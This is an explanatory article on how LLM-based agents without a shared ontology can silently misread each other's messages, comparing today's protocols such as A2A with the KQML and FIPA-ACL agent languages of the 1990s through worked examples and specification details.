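# Meaning drift between language-model agents without a shared ontology, compared with KQML and FIPA

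## How two agents can exchange a valid message and understand different things

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, an organisation or another program, with some freedom in how it does so. Agents that work together send each other messages. For example, a planning agent might ask a booking agent for a flight, or a sales agent might ask a billing agent to write to customers. This works only if the sender and receiver attach the same meaning to the words. The designers of KQML and FIPA-ACL, the agent languages of the 1990s, assumed that both sides would interpret a message through a common ontology, an agreed set of definitions. Agents built on large language models (LLMs) mostly have no common ontology, so they write to each other in ordinary language and each infers what the other meant. NLIP, a 2025 standard from Ecma International, is designed to let each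 agent keep its own definitions.

Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, describe how the task of establishing meaning has moved from one part of the system to another. In the 1990s the agent platform handled it. In the 2000s the Semantic Web project tried to put meaning into the data as machine-readable labels. Now the model works out the meaning when it reads. Petrova and colleagues argue that each generation fails in the part it relied on for this task. If they are right, today's failures should occur in the model's interpretation, which the other agent cannot inspect.

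### The layers of a message

In a hypothetical company, the sales agent counts customers as "active" if they bought something within the last 12 months, while the billing agent counts only those who bought within the last 30 days. The sales agent's definition covers 4,000 customers and the billing agent's covers 900. The sales agent sends the message "Send the renewal offer to all active customers." The billing agent sends 900 offers and reports that it has finished. All 900 recipients are among the 4,000 customers the sales agent meant, but the other 3,100 do not receive the offer.

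The message itself was fine by every test that engineers normally run:

| Layer | What a check at this layer tests | Result for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | The message arrived whole, from the right sender | Pass |
| Format | The required fields are there, with the right types | Pass |
| Performative (the kind of act: telling, asking, requesting) | The receiver takes the message as a request | Pass |
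| Content (what the message says about the domain) | Both agents mean the same customers | No check; they differ on 3,100 |

The order could be sent without trouble over A2A, a protocol for messages between agents that Google launched in 2025. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a message has an identifier, a role, one or more parts and some optional fields. The role only shows whether the client or the server sent the message. A part holds text, a file or arbitrary structured data. The message has no field for a performative or an ontology, though two developers could agree to put either in the free-form metadata. Once the billing agent has sent its 900 offers, it can set the task to "completed", the state for a task that has finished successfully.

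A mismatch in format causes an error, but a disagreement between two agents about what "active" means does not. For example, Google Cloud's *Message*, a reference page for the same object, has a field named "content" where the specification has "parts". A receiver that requires "parts" will immediately reject a message that uses "content", and a developer will see the error and fix it.

An agent can misread a message's performative even when it understands the content. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a government assistant that drafts a letter to a defence ministry, whose own assistant reads it as a directive when the sender meant a query. Queries and directives look nearly alike in official correspondence. The misreading would be disastrous even if both assistants agreed on which troops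 and which border the letter concerned.

Output can pass a format check and still have the wrong content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving 21 language models a text, a question and a schema (a machine-readable list of fields, types and allowed values) and asking for an answer in that form. GPT-5.4, the top model overall, produced output that fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the answer key. This gap overstates how often the models got the meaning wrong, because "United States" got no credit where the key had "American", and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning where they could. Still, the values that were actually wrong had all passed the validator. The benchmark also tested how well models read a document rather than another agent's message.

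Protocol designers have put most of their work into the layers that are easier to check. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, rated 18 agent protocols on transport, structure and what they call the semantic layer, meaning support for clarifying a request, keeping a common context and verifying an interpretation. Most did well on transport and structure, but only a few, including A2A, Agora and PXP, had fairly explicit support for the semantic layer. The ratings cover specifications, so a careful developer may well have built the missing checks into a particular system, but each developer then has to build them again.

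### Ontologies, shared and local

An ontology specifies the concepts in a domain, the relations between them and the rules that limit what the terms can mean. The usual reference, Gruber's *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* (1993), defines it as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", where a conceptualization is the things and relations that a program treats as existing. In Gruber's example ontology, a physical quantity must have both a magnitude and a unit of measure, so "3 metres" qualifies but "3" alone does not. A schema that requires only a number in a field named "length" would accept the 3, and the receiver would have to guess between metres and feet.

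A shared ontology is one that sender and receiver both use to interpret the content of a message. In Gruber's account, an agent keeps its commitment to an ontology as long as its observable actions don't contradict the definitions. The agents need not know the same facts, and neither has to be able to answer every question the vocabulary allows. *Ontology*, a later encyclopedia entry (Gruber, 2009), describes the ontology as an interface, so an agent may store its knowledge internally in any form.

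Gruber recommends the weakest set of rules that still supports the communication at hand, so that each party stays free to specialise, but an ontology designed this way can still allow misunderstandings. Suppose the company's ontology contained the term "active customer" and only one rule, that every active customer is a customer. Both agents would comply with it, and 3,100 people would still miss the offer. A shared ontology prevents this error only if it specifies the 12 months.

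A local ontology is the set of concepts that one agent uses internally. It is explicit if someone has written it down, as a schema, a set of database fields or a query with a date in it, and implicit if it exists only in a model's weights (the numbers set by training), its prompt and the rest of its context. Mismatches between explicit ontologies are easier to repair because an engineer can compare the two and find "365" in one and "30" in the other. An implicit ontology may have no such line, in which case the engineer can only give the agent cases and watch how it classifies them. Even two copies of the same model can have different local ontologies, if one prompt is about annual subscriptions and the other is about monthly invoices. Many working agents combine both kinds, using a language model to read the request and a database to answer it.

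Agents can use ordinary language and a shared ontology together. Schneider and Cunningham, in *Ontological Foundations of Natural Language Communication in Multiagent Systems*, built a small system that turned English sentences into logical formulas. It represented "joan liked marcel" as the existence of a liking event, with Joan as the one who has the experience and Marcel as its object. The system could do this reliably because its builders had given it a fixed set of categories, modelled on those they believed its human users held. They insist that agents must share a language's intended model as well as the language itself. Finin, Labrou and Mayfield, in *KQML as an agent communication language*, make much the same point about formal notations, where agents must also share the unstated assumptions behind the symbols.

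### The double translation

Without a shared ontology, a message between two LLM agents undergoes two translations. In the constructed case they run as follows.

1. The sales agent starts from an internal structure, in effect a filter: last purchase no more than 12 months ago.
2. It turns the filter into text. The phrase "active customers" replaces the condition, and the figure 12 disappears.
3. The channel delivers the text, character for character.
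4. The billing agent turns the text into a structure of its own. Its context links "active" to the monthly billing cycle, so the new filter has 30 days in it.
5. It runs the filter and sends the offers.

Step 2 drops the figure and step 4 introduces a different one, but neither step looks like a mistake to the agent performing it. "Active customers" is a reasonable short name for the first filter, and the second filter is a reasonable interpretation of that name.

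Abbaschian gives the chain a formal shape. Write $M$ for the meaning the sender wants to convey. An encoding $E$ turns it into a signal $X$, the channel delivers a received signal $\hat{X}$, and a decoding $D$ turns that into a reconstructed meaning $\hat{M}$. Claude Shannon's theory of communication, from 1948, concerns the distance between $X$ and $\hat{X}$, and it takes the encoding and decoding rules as known and fixed. Abbaschian's objection is that between two people $E$ and $D$ are private. Each depends on a picture of the world that the other party cannot inspect, so $\hat{X}$ can equal $X$ exactly while $\hat{M}$ differs from $M$. The same holds for two agents with separate local ontologies. A misunderstanding occurs, on this account, when

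$$d(M,\hat{M}) \geq \tau,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two meanings and $\tau$ is the point at which the distance matters, because the receiver would act or conclude differently.

Abbaschian does not give concrete values for $d$ and $\tau$, so the formula is more useful for thinking than for measuring. For a single term, though, $d$ has an obvious candidate. A term's extension is the set of cases to which an agent applies it, and $d$ could be the number of cases in one agent's extension but not the other's. Here that number is 3,100. If every customer had bought something each month, it would have been zero, and the agents could have used the two definitions for years without a discrepancy, until buying habits changed.

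### Meaning drift and what it is not

Meaning drift is a difference between what a message commits its sender to and what the receiver takes it to mean. Several other problems resemble it but need different solutions.

Ambiguity is a property of the message alone. "Book a flight to Springfield", an example from Yuan and colleagues, is ambiguous because Illinois and Massachusetts each have a Springfield. Drift occurs if the booking agent picks Illinois when the sender meant Massachusetts, but not if it asks which one. Similarly, an order that gives no date for the mailing leads to drift only if the receiver fills in a default that conflicts with what the sender meant.

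A third case is declared loss, where some of the meaning is lost but both agents know it and can decide what to do. For example, the billing agent might reply that its records go back only 30 days, so its list covers only part of what the sales agent wanted. A factual error leaves the meaning intact. If a failed import has deleted one customer's March purchase, the two agents may agree completely on what "active" means and still disagree about whether she is active. The record needs correcting, and better definitions would not help. Abbaschian also excludes disagreement, where the receiver understands the message correctly and rejects it.

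Meaning can change in a single translation, as the renewal offer shows, even though the word "drift" suggests something gradual. Fleming, De Saint Marc and colleagues (2026) use the term "ontological drift" in *Scaling Multi-agent Systems* and give a similar example, in which one agent takes "User" to mean a database entry and another takes it to mean the currently active session.

Drift can also build up over several hops, where a hop is one agent passing a message to another and the receiver interpreting it. If the billing agent tells a reporting agent that the company has 900 active customers, the reporting agent may divide last year's renewals by 900, and its chart will show no trace of the original order. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested this kind of drift with a three-hop pipeline that turned technical product reports into advertising copy. A language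 model compared the copy with the reports and found drift throughout. Some of that difference is expected, because advertising is meant to differ from a technical report. But the later agents had no access to the original report, so they could not have checked their work against it.

The third form appears over time, when someone changes an agent but the messages stay the same. If an engineer shortens the sales agent's window from 12 months to six, or replaces its model, "active customers" no longer means what it did last week. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports that, during tests of an analytics platform, nothing ensured that all agents used the same version of the domain definitions, so one agent could use version 1 of a factory's station hierarchy while another used version 2. It does not report how often this led to a wrong answer. Meanings can also drift without an update. *Risks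 and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep adapting to one another until their shared vocabulary no longer matches the facts, although no single agent made an error that started it.

### Silent drift

Silent drift is meaning drift that raises no error, refusal or question, so both agents proceed as if they agreed. The renewal offer is an example. Drift of any size can be silent, but Abbaschian notes that a large divergence may be easier to catch than a small one, because it leaves stranger traces. If the billing agent had taken "active" to mean "logged in at this moment" and mailed 12 people, somebody would probably have noticed, whereas a mailing to 900 people looks normal.

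Any of the following could have exposed the mismatch:

- The sales agent writes the condition into the order: "all customers who bought within the last 12 months".
- The schema for such orders has a required field for the time window, so that an order without one fails the format check.
- The billing agent asks what "active" means. A2A has a task state for this, "input required", but the agent must first notice that there is something to ask.
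- The billing agent sends a read-back, a reply in which the receiver restates its interpretation so that the sender can confirm or correct it. "I will write to all active customers" is useless here. "I will write to the 900 customers who bought in the last 30 days" settles the matter.
- The sales agent compares the number of offers sent with the 4,000 it expected.
- Somebody tests both agents on the same customers beforehand, which is the approach of *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026). The two agents classify 6,900 of the 10,000 alike, so the chance that they agree on ten customers drawn at random is $0.69^{10}$, or about 2.4%.

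The list leaves out the most natural check after the fact, auditing the 900 recipients, because it would not reveal the error. Every recipient is also active by the sales agent's definition. The errors are all omissions, so they do not appear in the file. If the roles had been reversed, the sales agent would have mailed 3,100 people whom the billing agent never meant to reach, and some of them might have complained.

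People catch many of these misunderstandings as they talk. In a survey of twelve languages that Abbaschian cites, speakers interrupted to repair a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding about once every 1.4 minutes. Designers of agent systems do not always want such interruptions. Fleming and colleagues propose software that rewrites messages between agents and learns from a reward that depends on whether the receiver completed the task "without asking for clarification". If the rewriting works, the receiver needs to ask fewer questions. But a receiver can also misunderstand a message without asking any, as the billing agent did.

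## KQML and an ontology agreed in advance

An agent often fails to notice that it has misread a message, so designers may prefer to settle meanings before agents exchange any messages. This was the approach of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a research programme that began around 1990 with money from the US defence research agency DARPA and other bodies. Its researchers were first concerned with the cost of building systems. Neches, Fikes and colleagues (1991), in *Enabling Technology For Knowledge Sharing*, complained that developers had to build a new knowledge base (a store of facts and rules for a program to reason with) from scratch for almost every system. Patil, Fikes and colleagues, in *The DARPA Knowledge Sharing Effort*, describe an alternative in which developers would assemble new systems from a library of existing parts, and the finished systems would consult one another while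 they ran.

### Form, vocabulary and exchange

Programs that share knowledge need a notation for it, definitions of its terms, and a way to request and send it. The Knowledge Sharing Effort had a working group for each of these, and a fourth for reducing differences between closely related notations.

The notation was KIF, the Knowledge Interchange Format, a version of first-order logic written as nested lists. In an example from Finin and colleagues, a personnel database contains the line `(salary 015-46-3946 widgets 72000)`, which gives an employee's number, department and salary. KIF fixes the grammar of this line, but not whether the 72,000 is in dollars or covers a year.

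Definitions that settle such questions belong in an ontology, and Ontolingua was the Effort's system for writing ontologies. *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993) presents it as a way to define a vocabulary once and use it in many systems. Each definition has text for human readers and KIF axioms that a program can enforce. Ontolingua translated the definitions into the notations of several existing reasoning systems. It later ran on a web server, where groups in different places could build an ontology from existing modules, check it for contradictions and publish it (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999, *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*).

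KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, specified how agents exchanged messages. It defined the performatives and the addressing, while the content could be written in KIF or any other notation.

### One message from sender to receiver

Finin and colleagues give the example of an agent called joe that wants the price of IBM shares:

```
(ask-one
  :sender      joe
  :receiver    stock-server
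  :language    LPROLOG
  :ontology    NYSE-TICKS
  :reply-with  ibm-stock
  :content     (PRICE IBM ?price))
```

The first word is the performative. The other items each have a label that starts with a colon, so their order does not matter.

| Item | Function |
|---|---|
| `ask-one` | Performative: joe wants one answer to a question |
| `:sender`, `:receiver` | Names of the two agents |
| `:language` | Notation of the content, here a form of the logic language Prolog |
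| `:ontology` | Name of the set of definitions behind the terms in the content |
| `:reply-with` | Label for the answer to repeat, so that joe can match it to the question |
| `:content` | The question itself, with `?price` as the blank to fill in |

The message then travels as follows.

1. Joe passes it to a router, a module that handles the network side. If joe did not know whom to ask, it could turn to a facilitator, an agent that keeps a register of what other agents offer. The stock server might earlier have advertised that it answers price queries under NYSE-TICKS.
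2. The router sends the message over an ordinary network connection or even by email.
3. The stock server's router reads the performative and calls the piece of code that the server's programmer wrote for `ask-one`.
4. That code looks for an entry that matches the content. The server may keep its prices in a plain database, as long as some wrapper code makes the database behave like a knowledge base.
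5. The server replies with a `tell` message that has the content `(PRICE IBM 14)`, the label `ibm-stock`, and the same language and ontology as the question.

The agent joe now has the number 14. If NYSE-TICKS defines PRICE as the price of the last trade in dollars, and both programmers followed that definition, joe will interpret the number correctly. But the exchange would look the same if the server's programmer had used yesterday's closing price. The software needs the string "NYSE-TICKS" only to sort and route messages, which it can do without reading the definitions.

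### Why KQML ignored the content

KQML's designers deliberately left message content opaque. Researchers in the early 1990s had not agreed on a notation for knowledge, and some thought it too early to try. Finin and colleagues call it "a heavy constraint" to make every application use the same one. Agents could instead send KIF, Prolog or database queries in the same kind of envelope, and a router could deliver messages whose content it could not read. Labrou and colleagues report that KQML implementations ignored the content except to find where it ended. Developers at Stanford used a variant called ACL that required KIF as the content language, so their facilitators could examine and translate the content.

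*Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language* (Finin, Weber and colleagues, 1993) requires every constant in the content to come from the named ontology, or from the content language's standard ontology if the sender names none. A receiver could enforce this rule by looking up each constant. The lookup would catch constants missing from the ontology, but not listed ones that the sender uses in another sense.

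KQML's error messages also didn't cover the case where two agents use the same name for different things. *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification* (Labrou and Finin, 1997) lists three reasons for an agent to reply with `error`: the message is badly formed, a parameter has a wrong value, or the message breaks the rules of the conversation. In one of its examples, an agent asks about a relation called `bar` and rejects the answer because it is about `foo`. If the answer had been about `bar`, the agent would have accepted it even if the other agent used that name for something else. The other negative reply, `sorry`, is for an agent that understands the message but has no answer. An agent that wrongly believes it understands a message has no reason to send either reply.

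The 1993 specification also defines a message's meaning entirely from the sender's side. An agent that sends `tell` states that the sentence is in its own knowledge base. The designers reasonably wanted receivers to be free to decide how to respond, since independent agents may have conflicting aims. As a result, though, KQML had no rule for how the receiver interprets the sentence.

An example in that specification shows how much this left to the ontology. One agent asks for the torque of a motor, and the other answers "12 kgf". Both messages name an ontology called "motors". But a kilogram-force is a unit of force, and torque is force multiplied by distance. The torque is about 118 newton-metres if the missing distance is a metre, but about 1.2 if it is a centimetre. The motors ontology may have defined "kgf" as shorthand for one of these, or the example may contain a slip, but the message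 is valid KQML in either case. The engineering ontologies that Gruber helped to write include a quantity's physical dimension as well as its unit, so a program could reject a torque expressed as a force, though somebody would have to write that axiom and run the check outside KQML.

The receiver of a KQML message could not follow the name of an ontology to its definitions. Labrou and Finin, in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, proposed encoding messages in XML, a general markup format, partly because parameter values could then be links instead of bare words. With bare words, two agents could exchange messages under the name NYSE-TICKS while holding different versions of that ontology, unless their designers had put a version number in the name.

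### Why translation was not enough

Finin and colleagues divide mutual understanding into two tasks: translating between representation languages and sharing what the terms mean. They argue that the first cannot replace the second, because a translator has only what is written in a knowledge base, and its builders leave some assumptions unstated. They give the analogy of a physicist and a car enthusiast who both speak English but understand "velocity" differently.

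Gruber gives the equation $f = kx + c$ as a more technical example. An engineer works out from context which symbols are constants, whether they stand for forces or lengths, and which units apply. A translator could turn the equation into KIF as `(= f (+ (* k x) c))` without specifying any of this. Likewise, the sales agent's order from the previous section could be translated into KIF and then into the billing agent's notation without error, but the word "active" would pass through only as a name, and 3,100 customers would still miss the offer.

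What a common format does save is programming work. Suppose there are $n$ representation languages and a developer wants to translate from any one to any other. Each language needs a translator into each of the $n-1$ others, which makes

$$n(n-1)$$

translators in all. With KIF in the middle, each language needs only one translator into KIF and one out of it, or $2n$. For ten languages that is 20 translators instead of 90. An eleventh language would require 20 more direct translators, but only two more with KIF. The saving starts above three languages, where both methods need six. For two languages KIF is the worse choice, with four translators instead of two.

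The count does not reflect that some translators were harder to write than others. Patil and colleagues report that translating into KIF caused little trouble but translating out of it is intractable in general, because the same proposition can take many equivalent forms in KIF and a program for a narrower language will recognise only some of them. They hoped that rewrite rules, with a user's help, would handle most practical cases. Finin and colleagues, who give the formula in a footnote, add that researchers still disagreed about the merits of a common interchange format.

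If ten agents each define "active customer" differently, a developer can relate each definition to one in a shared ontology instead of comparing every pair. But someone first has to notice that the billing agent's definition uses 30 days and the sales agent's uses 12 months. In the KQML projects, people did this, though researchers have since tried to automate ontology matching.

### What commitment leaves unobserved

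An agent meets Gruber's test for *ontological commitment* if its observable actions are consistent with the ontology's definitions. The test is based on Allen Newell's idea of the knowledge level, at which an observer says a program knows something if it acts as though it does. For agents that exchange messages, the relevant actions are their statements, questions and answers.

However, an observer sees only the cases that come up. Suppose the company adopts an ontology that defines an active customer as one who bought something in the last 12 months, but nobody changes the billing agent's 30-day filter. If asked, the billing agent still correctly reports that a customer who bought last week is active and that one who left three years ago is inactive. Its answers agree with the ontology for 6,900 of the company's 10,000 customers, and only a question about one of the other 3,100 could expose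 the violation. Even then, the agent that asked would need the purchase date to recognise the answer as wrong.

Agents can also comply with every axiom and still mean different things. Patil and colleagues partially define the relation "above" with two conditions. It holds only between objects that have a location, and it is transitive, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Both conditions are also true of "below", so an agent that swapped the two words would never violate them. The prose part of the definition would presumably rule out the mistake, but only a human reader could apply it.

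For this kind of problem, Gruber advises designers to define a distinction as tightly as they can once they decide it is worth making. This is sound advice, but it requires them to foresee which distinctions will matter. He deliberately leaves other definitions open. His engineering ontology makes every real number a magnitude without restricting magnitudes to real numbers, so that later users can add vectors.

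KQML had no performative for checking an agent's commitment to an ontology, and how to check it was still a research topic at the end of the 1990s. Waterson and Preece (1999), in *Verifying ontological commitment in knowledge-based systems*, call such checks a prerequisite for systems to work together reliably.

### Where developers used KQML, and how it split into dialects

The best-documented early use was the Palo Alto Collaborative Testbed, or PACT, in which four engineering teams at different sites connected their existing design tools. Each tool modelled a different aspect of a small robotic arm, such as its control software, mechanics or power supply. The agents exchanged simulation data and notified one another of design changes. If an engineer replaced a motor, for example, an agent subscribed to changes in the motor type would be notified and could work out the consequences.

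PACT also gives the clearest evidence of where a shared ontology came from, in this case an agreement among the agents' programmers. According to the 1993 specification, the developers first discussed what information the tools needed from one another. They then agreed on its form and meaning, and each tool received a wrapper that translated into and out of the shared terms. The specification describes the result as an implicit ontology that reflected offline agreements. The teams encoded it in KIF and Ontolingua during the experiments. Patil and colleagues report that KIF met the needs of PACT and a similar project, though they concede that the experiments had not yet made severe demands on it.

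That similar project, Designworld, used 18 programs on six computers to design, build and repair small electronic circuits. Another group used KQML to connect existing programs for military transport, including a planner and a scheduler. Finin and colleagues describe the applications up to 1995 as prototypes and demonstrations. Later systems included InfoSleuth, which combined information from different sources and had an agent to help with ontologies, and CIIMPLEX, which was for planning and scheduling in manufacturing.

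Labrou and colleagues concluded in 1999 that different KQML implementations generally could not interoperate. Each project had written its own software for composing and reading messages, with its own way of naming agents and small variations in syntax. No official body had approved a fixed specification, and research groups had little to gain from connecting their systems to those of others. Labrou and Finin add that "using KQML" had in practice come to mean parsing messages and putting them in a queue. Meanwhile, researchers argued mostly about how to define performatives in terms of agents' beliefs and intentions, and this dispute continued over KQML's successor, FIPA-ACL.

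Even a performative could change its meaning. In the 1993 specification, an agent sends `deny` to state that an earlier message no longer applies to it. In the 1997 proposal, `deny` means that the agent holds the sentence in the content to be false. Suppose the stock server has told joe that IBM is at 14 and then loses its data feed. Under the 1993 definition, it could truthfully deny the earlier message because it no longer has a price. Under the 1997 definition, it would be stating that the price is not 14, which it has no data to support. The two versions also differ in layout, so a strict parser might have rejected the old form, but an agent that accepted either layout could have misinterpreted the message.

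### What the shared ontology secured, and its price

Gruber says that committing to a common ontology guarantees consistency but not completeness. Consistency would have been enough in the renewal case if the ontology and both agents' filters had included the 12 months. A developer who suspected a mistake could also have compared each agent's code with the written definition.

The guarantee held only if the definition included the distinction that mattered, both agents used the same version of it, and each programmer connected the agent's data to it correctly. KQML checked none of these conditions. The PACT teams could meet them because they knew one another and were building towards the same demonstration.

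Writing the definitions was slow. When the Effort's ontology group met in March 1991, its members disagreed about whether it was premature to standardise ontologies, especially ones meant to cover many tasks. They settled for smaller experiments in which two or more research groups would look for knowledge worth sharing. One early proposal, for describing how devices behave over time, later split into several ontologies because different kinds of models needed different parts of it.

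Gruber shows that even a physical quantity is easy to define badly. His first definition, which he then criticises, requires the magnitude to be in a particular computer format for numbers and allows only seven units, including the metre, the second and the kilogram. A tool that measured in feet could not have committed to this definition. His revision accepts any real number and leaves the list of units open.

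Changing a definition makes an ontology harder to maintain than adding a term does. Gruber recommends designing an ontology so that users can add terms without revising the existing ones, which protects agents that already depend on it. This design would not help the company if management shortened the window for counting a customer as active, because every agent that used the term would need the new definition at the same time.

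In a 2004 interview titled "Every Ontology Is a Treaty", which he recalls on his page *Ontologies/Knowledge Sharing*, Gruber argued that people design ontologies in a social context and predicted that top-down attempts to standardise them would fail. The PACT developers had negotiated their ontology in person, but developers whose agents first interact on an open network have had no such negotiation, even if both agents use the same name for their ontology.

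## FIPA-ACL and its graded translations between ontologies

Developers who expected their agents to communicate with unfamiliar agents over a network needed a standard that no single research group owned. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a Swiss non-profit organisation, began work on one in 1996 and had 56 members in 17 countries by January 2000. Its message language, FIPA-ACL, first appeared in 1997. Like a KQML message, a FIPA-ACL message has a performative, addresses, and content in a language that the sender names.

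FIPA also kept KQML's reliance on an agreed vocabulary. In its *Ontology Service Specification*, FIPA (2000) assumes that any two agents in conversation use the same ontology for their subject. The ontology may be a published document or exist only in the agents' code. Agents with hard-coded ontologies can still understand each other fully if their programmers built in the same concepts. FIPA called this a strong constraint in an open environment, where agents from different organisations may start to communicate.

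### The parts of a message that concern its content

In the *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) gives an example in which agent j asks agent i for an offer to sell 50 boxes of plums. Slightly simplified, the message is:

```
(cfp
  :sender    j
  :receiver  i
  :language  fipa-sl
  :ontology  fruit-market
  :content   ((sell plum 50)
              (any ?x (and (= (price plum) ?x) (< ?x 10)))))
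```

The performative `cfp` stands for "call for proposals". The content consists of the action that j wants and a condition that the price of plums, `?x`, is below 10. A sender can describe the content with these parameters:

| Parameter | What the sender names | When the sender may omit it |
|---|---|---|
| `language` | The formal language of the content, here FIPA-SL, a logic notation | The receiver can be expected to know the language |
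| `encoding` | The way the content expression is encoded | The envelope around the message gives the encoding instead |
| `ontology` | The ontology or ontologies that give the symbols a meaning | The community of agents commonly understands which one applies |

FIPA-ACL has 13 message parameters, and only the performative is mandatory. In the final *ACL Message Structure Specification*, FIPA (2002) allows a sender to omit others if the receiver can deduce them from the conversation. But FIPA provides no mechanism for deducing them, and it warns that implementations that omit parameters may fail to work together. Omitting the ontology is harmless among agents built by one team, but on an open network the sender and receiver may assume different default ontologies.

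The plum message depends heavily on its ontology. The word "boxes" appears only in FIPA's English explanation, while the content has only the number 50. The price limit has no currency, and the message doesn't show whether it applies to a plum, a box or the whole order. The `fruit-market` ontology would have to specify all this, and the programmer of agent i would have to follow it.

In October 2002, two months before the message structure became a standard, FIPA added a sentence to the definition of `content` to acknowledge that the receiver, which is meant to interpret the content, may interpret a referential expression differently from the sender. A referential expression picks something out by description, such as "the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom". In one of FIPA's examples the answer is Tony Blair, but an agent that evaluated the same description today would get a different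 person. The experimental version from FIPA (2000) does not include the added sentence, and the final version has no procedure for detecting when the two interpretations differ.

### What a `not-understood` reply can catch

An agent that cannot understand a message can reply with `not-understood`, the only performative that every FIPA-compliant agent must implement. The agent includes the original message and a reason in the reply, and tells the sender that nothing has happened as a result of the message. In FIPA's example, an agent receives a question under an ontology named "www", which it does not recognise, and gives the reason `(unknown (ontology "www"))`. FIPA doesn't guarantee that the sender will understand the reason.

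For the plum message, the reply works in some cases and not in others:

| Agent i's situation | Its likely reply |
|---|---|
| It does not know the `fruit-market` ontology | `not-understood` |
| It knows the ontology but has no symbol `plum` | `not-understood` |
| It expected a different performative at this point in the conversation | `not-understood` |
| It takes 50 to mean kilograms | A proposal |
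| It takes 10 to be the price of the whole order | A proposal |

In the last two rows, agent i recognises every symbol, so it has no reason to object. Agent j receives a well-formed offer and may accept it, and the mistake becomes apparent only when the plums arrive.

Developers often used the `not-understood` reply more crudely than FIPA intended. In *Agent Communication Semantics for Open Environments*, Willmott, Dale and Charlton describe work on Agentcities, an open test network of FIPA agents, and report that almost all agent systems analysed only part of a message's meaning. A developer could have an agent handle a small set of messages and reject all others, so `not-understood` might mean only that a message was outside that set.

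This inflexibility had an advantage. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, call older knowledge-based systems brittle because they fail on any question outside their rules. But failing is the safe response to an unfamiliar word. A language model can find some interpretation of almost any word, so an agent built on one is less likely to stop and report a problem. Bădică and colleagues ask how such agents will avoid the misreadings that formal languages were meant to limit. Formal languages did not prevent all of them, since the number of plums is ambiguous even in FIPA-SL.

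### One proposition and two agents' beliefs

FIPA defines its performatives in terms of what agents believe and intend. For `inform`, with which agent i tells agent j that a proposition $\varphi$ is true, the definition has a precondition and an intended effect:

$$\text{precondition: } B_i\varphi \land \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \lor \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi)$$

$$\text{intended effect: } B_j\varphi$$

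$B_i\varphi$ means that i believes $\varphi$. The rest of the precondition means that i does not think j already has a firm ($\mathit{Bif}$) or uncertain ($\mathit{Uif}$) view on whether $\varphi$ is true. If the exchange succeeds, j believes $\varphi$ too, though FIPA lets j decide whether to trust i.

The same $\varphi$ appears in both lines, so the definition assumes that the proposition means the same to both agents. In the renewal case, suppose the billing agent informs the sales agent that all active customers have received the offer. The billing agent believes this because it has written to all 900 customers who are active by its own definition, and the sales agent comes to believe it too. The exchange satisfies the definition of `inform`, but the sales agent now has a false belief about 3,100 people. To express this mismatch, a definition would need two propositions, $\varphi_i$ and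 $\varphi_j$, and an account of how they relate.

Munindar Singh (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages*, objected to defining messages by agents' beliefs. An outsider can see an agent's messages but not its mental states, so they cannot check whether an agent that sends `inform` believes what it says. A standard built on such definitions therefore has no test for compliance. Willmott and colleagues also list the reliance on unobservable mental attitudes among FIPA-ACL's known problems. FIPA assumed that senders were sincere and left insincere ones outside the scope of its specification.

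Singh proposed defining messages by their social effects, such as public commitments. An agent that sends `inform` would commit itself to the truth of the statement, and other agents could hold it to that. This would have made compliance much easier to test, but it would not have settled what the words mean. An auditor checking whether the billing agent had kept its commitment could examine the mailing list without knowing the agent's beliefs, but would still have to choose between the 30-day and 12-month definitions.

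### The Ontology Agent

FIPA foresaw that agents would have different ontologies. A technical committee began working on the problem in January 1998 and published its solution that October. The main component of the resulting Ontology Service is the Ontology Agent, which gives other agents access to ontologies on one or more servers. They can ask it to define a term, change an ontology, relate two ontologies, translate an expression or help find an ontology that two agents share.

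In one of FIPA's scenarios, a farmer wants pictures of diseased citrus trees. The farmer's agent sends the request to a picture agent and names a farming ontology. The picture agent has nothing under "citrus", so it asks the Ontology Agent for the kinds of citrus in that ontology. It learns that oranges and lemons are citrus, and sends pictures of those. KQML had no standard way for an agent to look up an ontology's definitions from its name.

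An Ontology Agent registers in FIPA's directory, which lists agents by the services they offer. Its entry lists the ontologies it holds and the translations it offers. For each translation, the entry gives a source, a target and a level that indicates how much of the meaning is preserved. FIPA's sample entry offers a translation from a telecoms ontology to a product ontology that may lose meaning, and another from the product ontology to an Italian version that loses none. The directory is not responsible for the validity of its entries.

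The entry can also include an ontology's version, but FIPA does not require it. In the specification's example, an Ontology Agent registers version 1.0 of the telecoms ontology, but the directory's reply to a later search omits the version number. An agent that relied on that reply would know the ontology's name but could not tell whether its own copy was out of date.

Translation between ontologies goes further than the translation between notations that KIF offered. In FIPA's example, an agent sends `(temperature today (F 50))` and asks for a translation into an Italian ontology. The Ontology Agent returns `(temperatura oggi (C 10))`, having replaced the words and converted the number from Fahrenheit to Celsius. It can convert the number because the sender stated the unit. If the message had contained only 50, the translator would have had to assume one.

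FIPA requires Ontology Agents to be able to discuss these tasks, but does not require them to carry them out. An agent may answer that it cannot translate. FIPA's reason is that translation and the search for a shared ontology are "in general very difficult and not always possible to realize".

### How two agents look for a shared ontology

If agent A uses ontology $O_1$ and wants a service from agent B, FIPA describes several ways to proceed:

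1. A sends its request and names $O_1$. If B knows the ontology, it performs the service. Otherwise it replies `not-understood`.
2. A searches the directory for an agent that offers the same service and supports $O_1$. FIPA expected this to be the most common solution.
3. A asks an Ontology Agent whether B knows the same ontology under another name, or a larger one that includes $O_1$.
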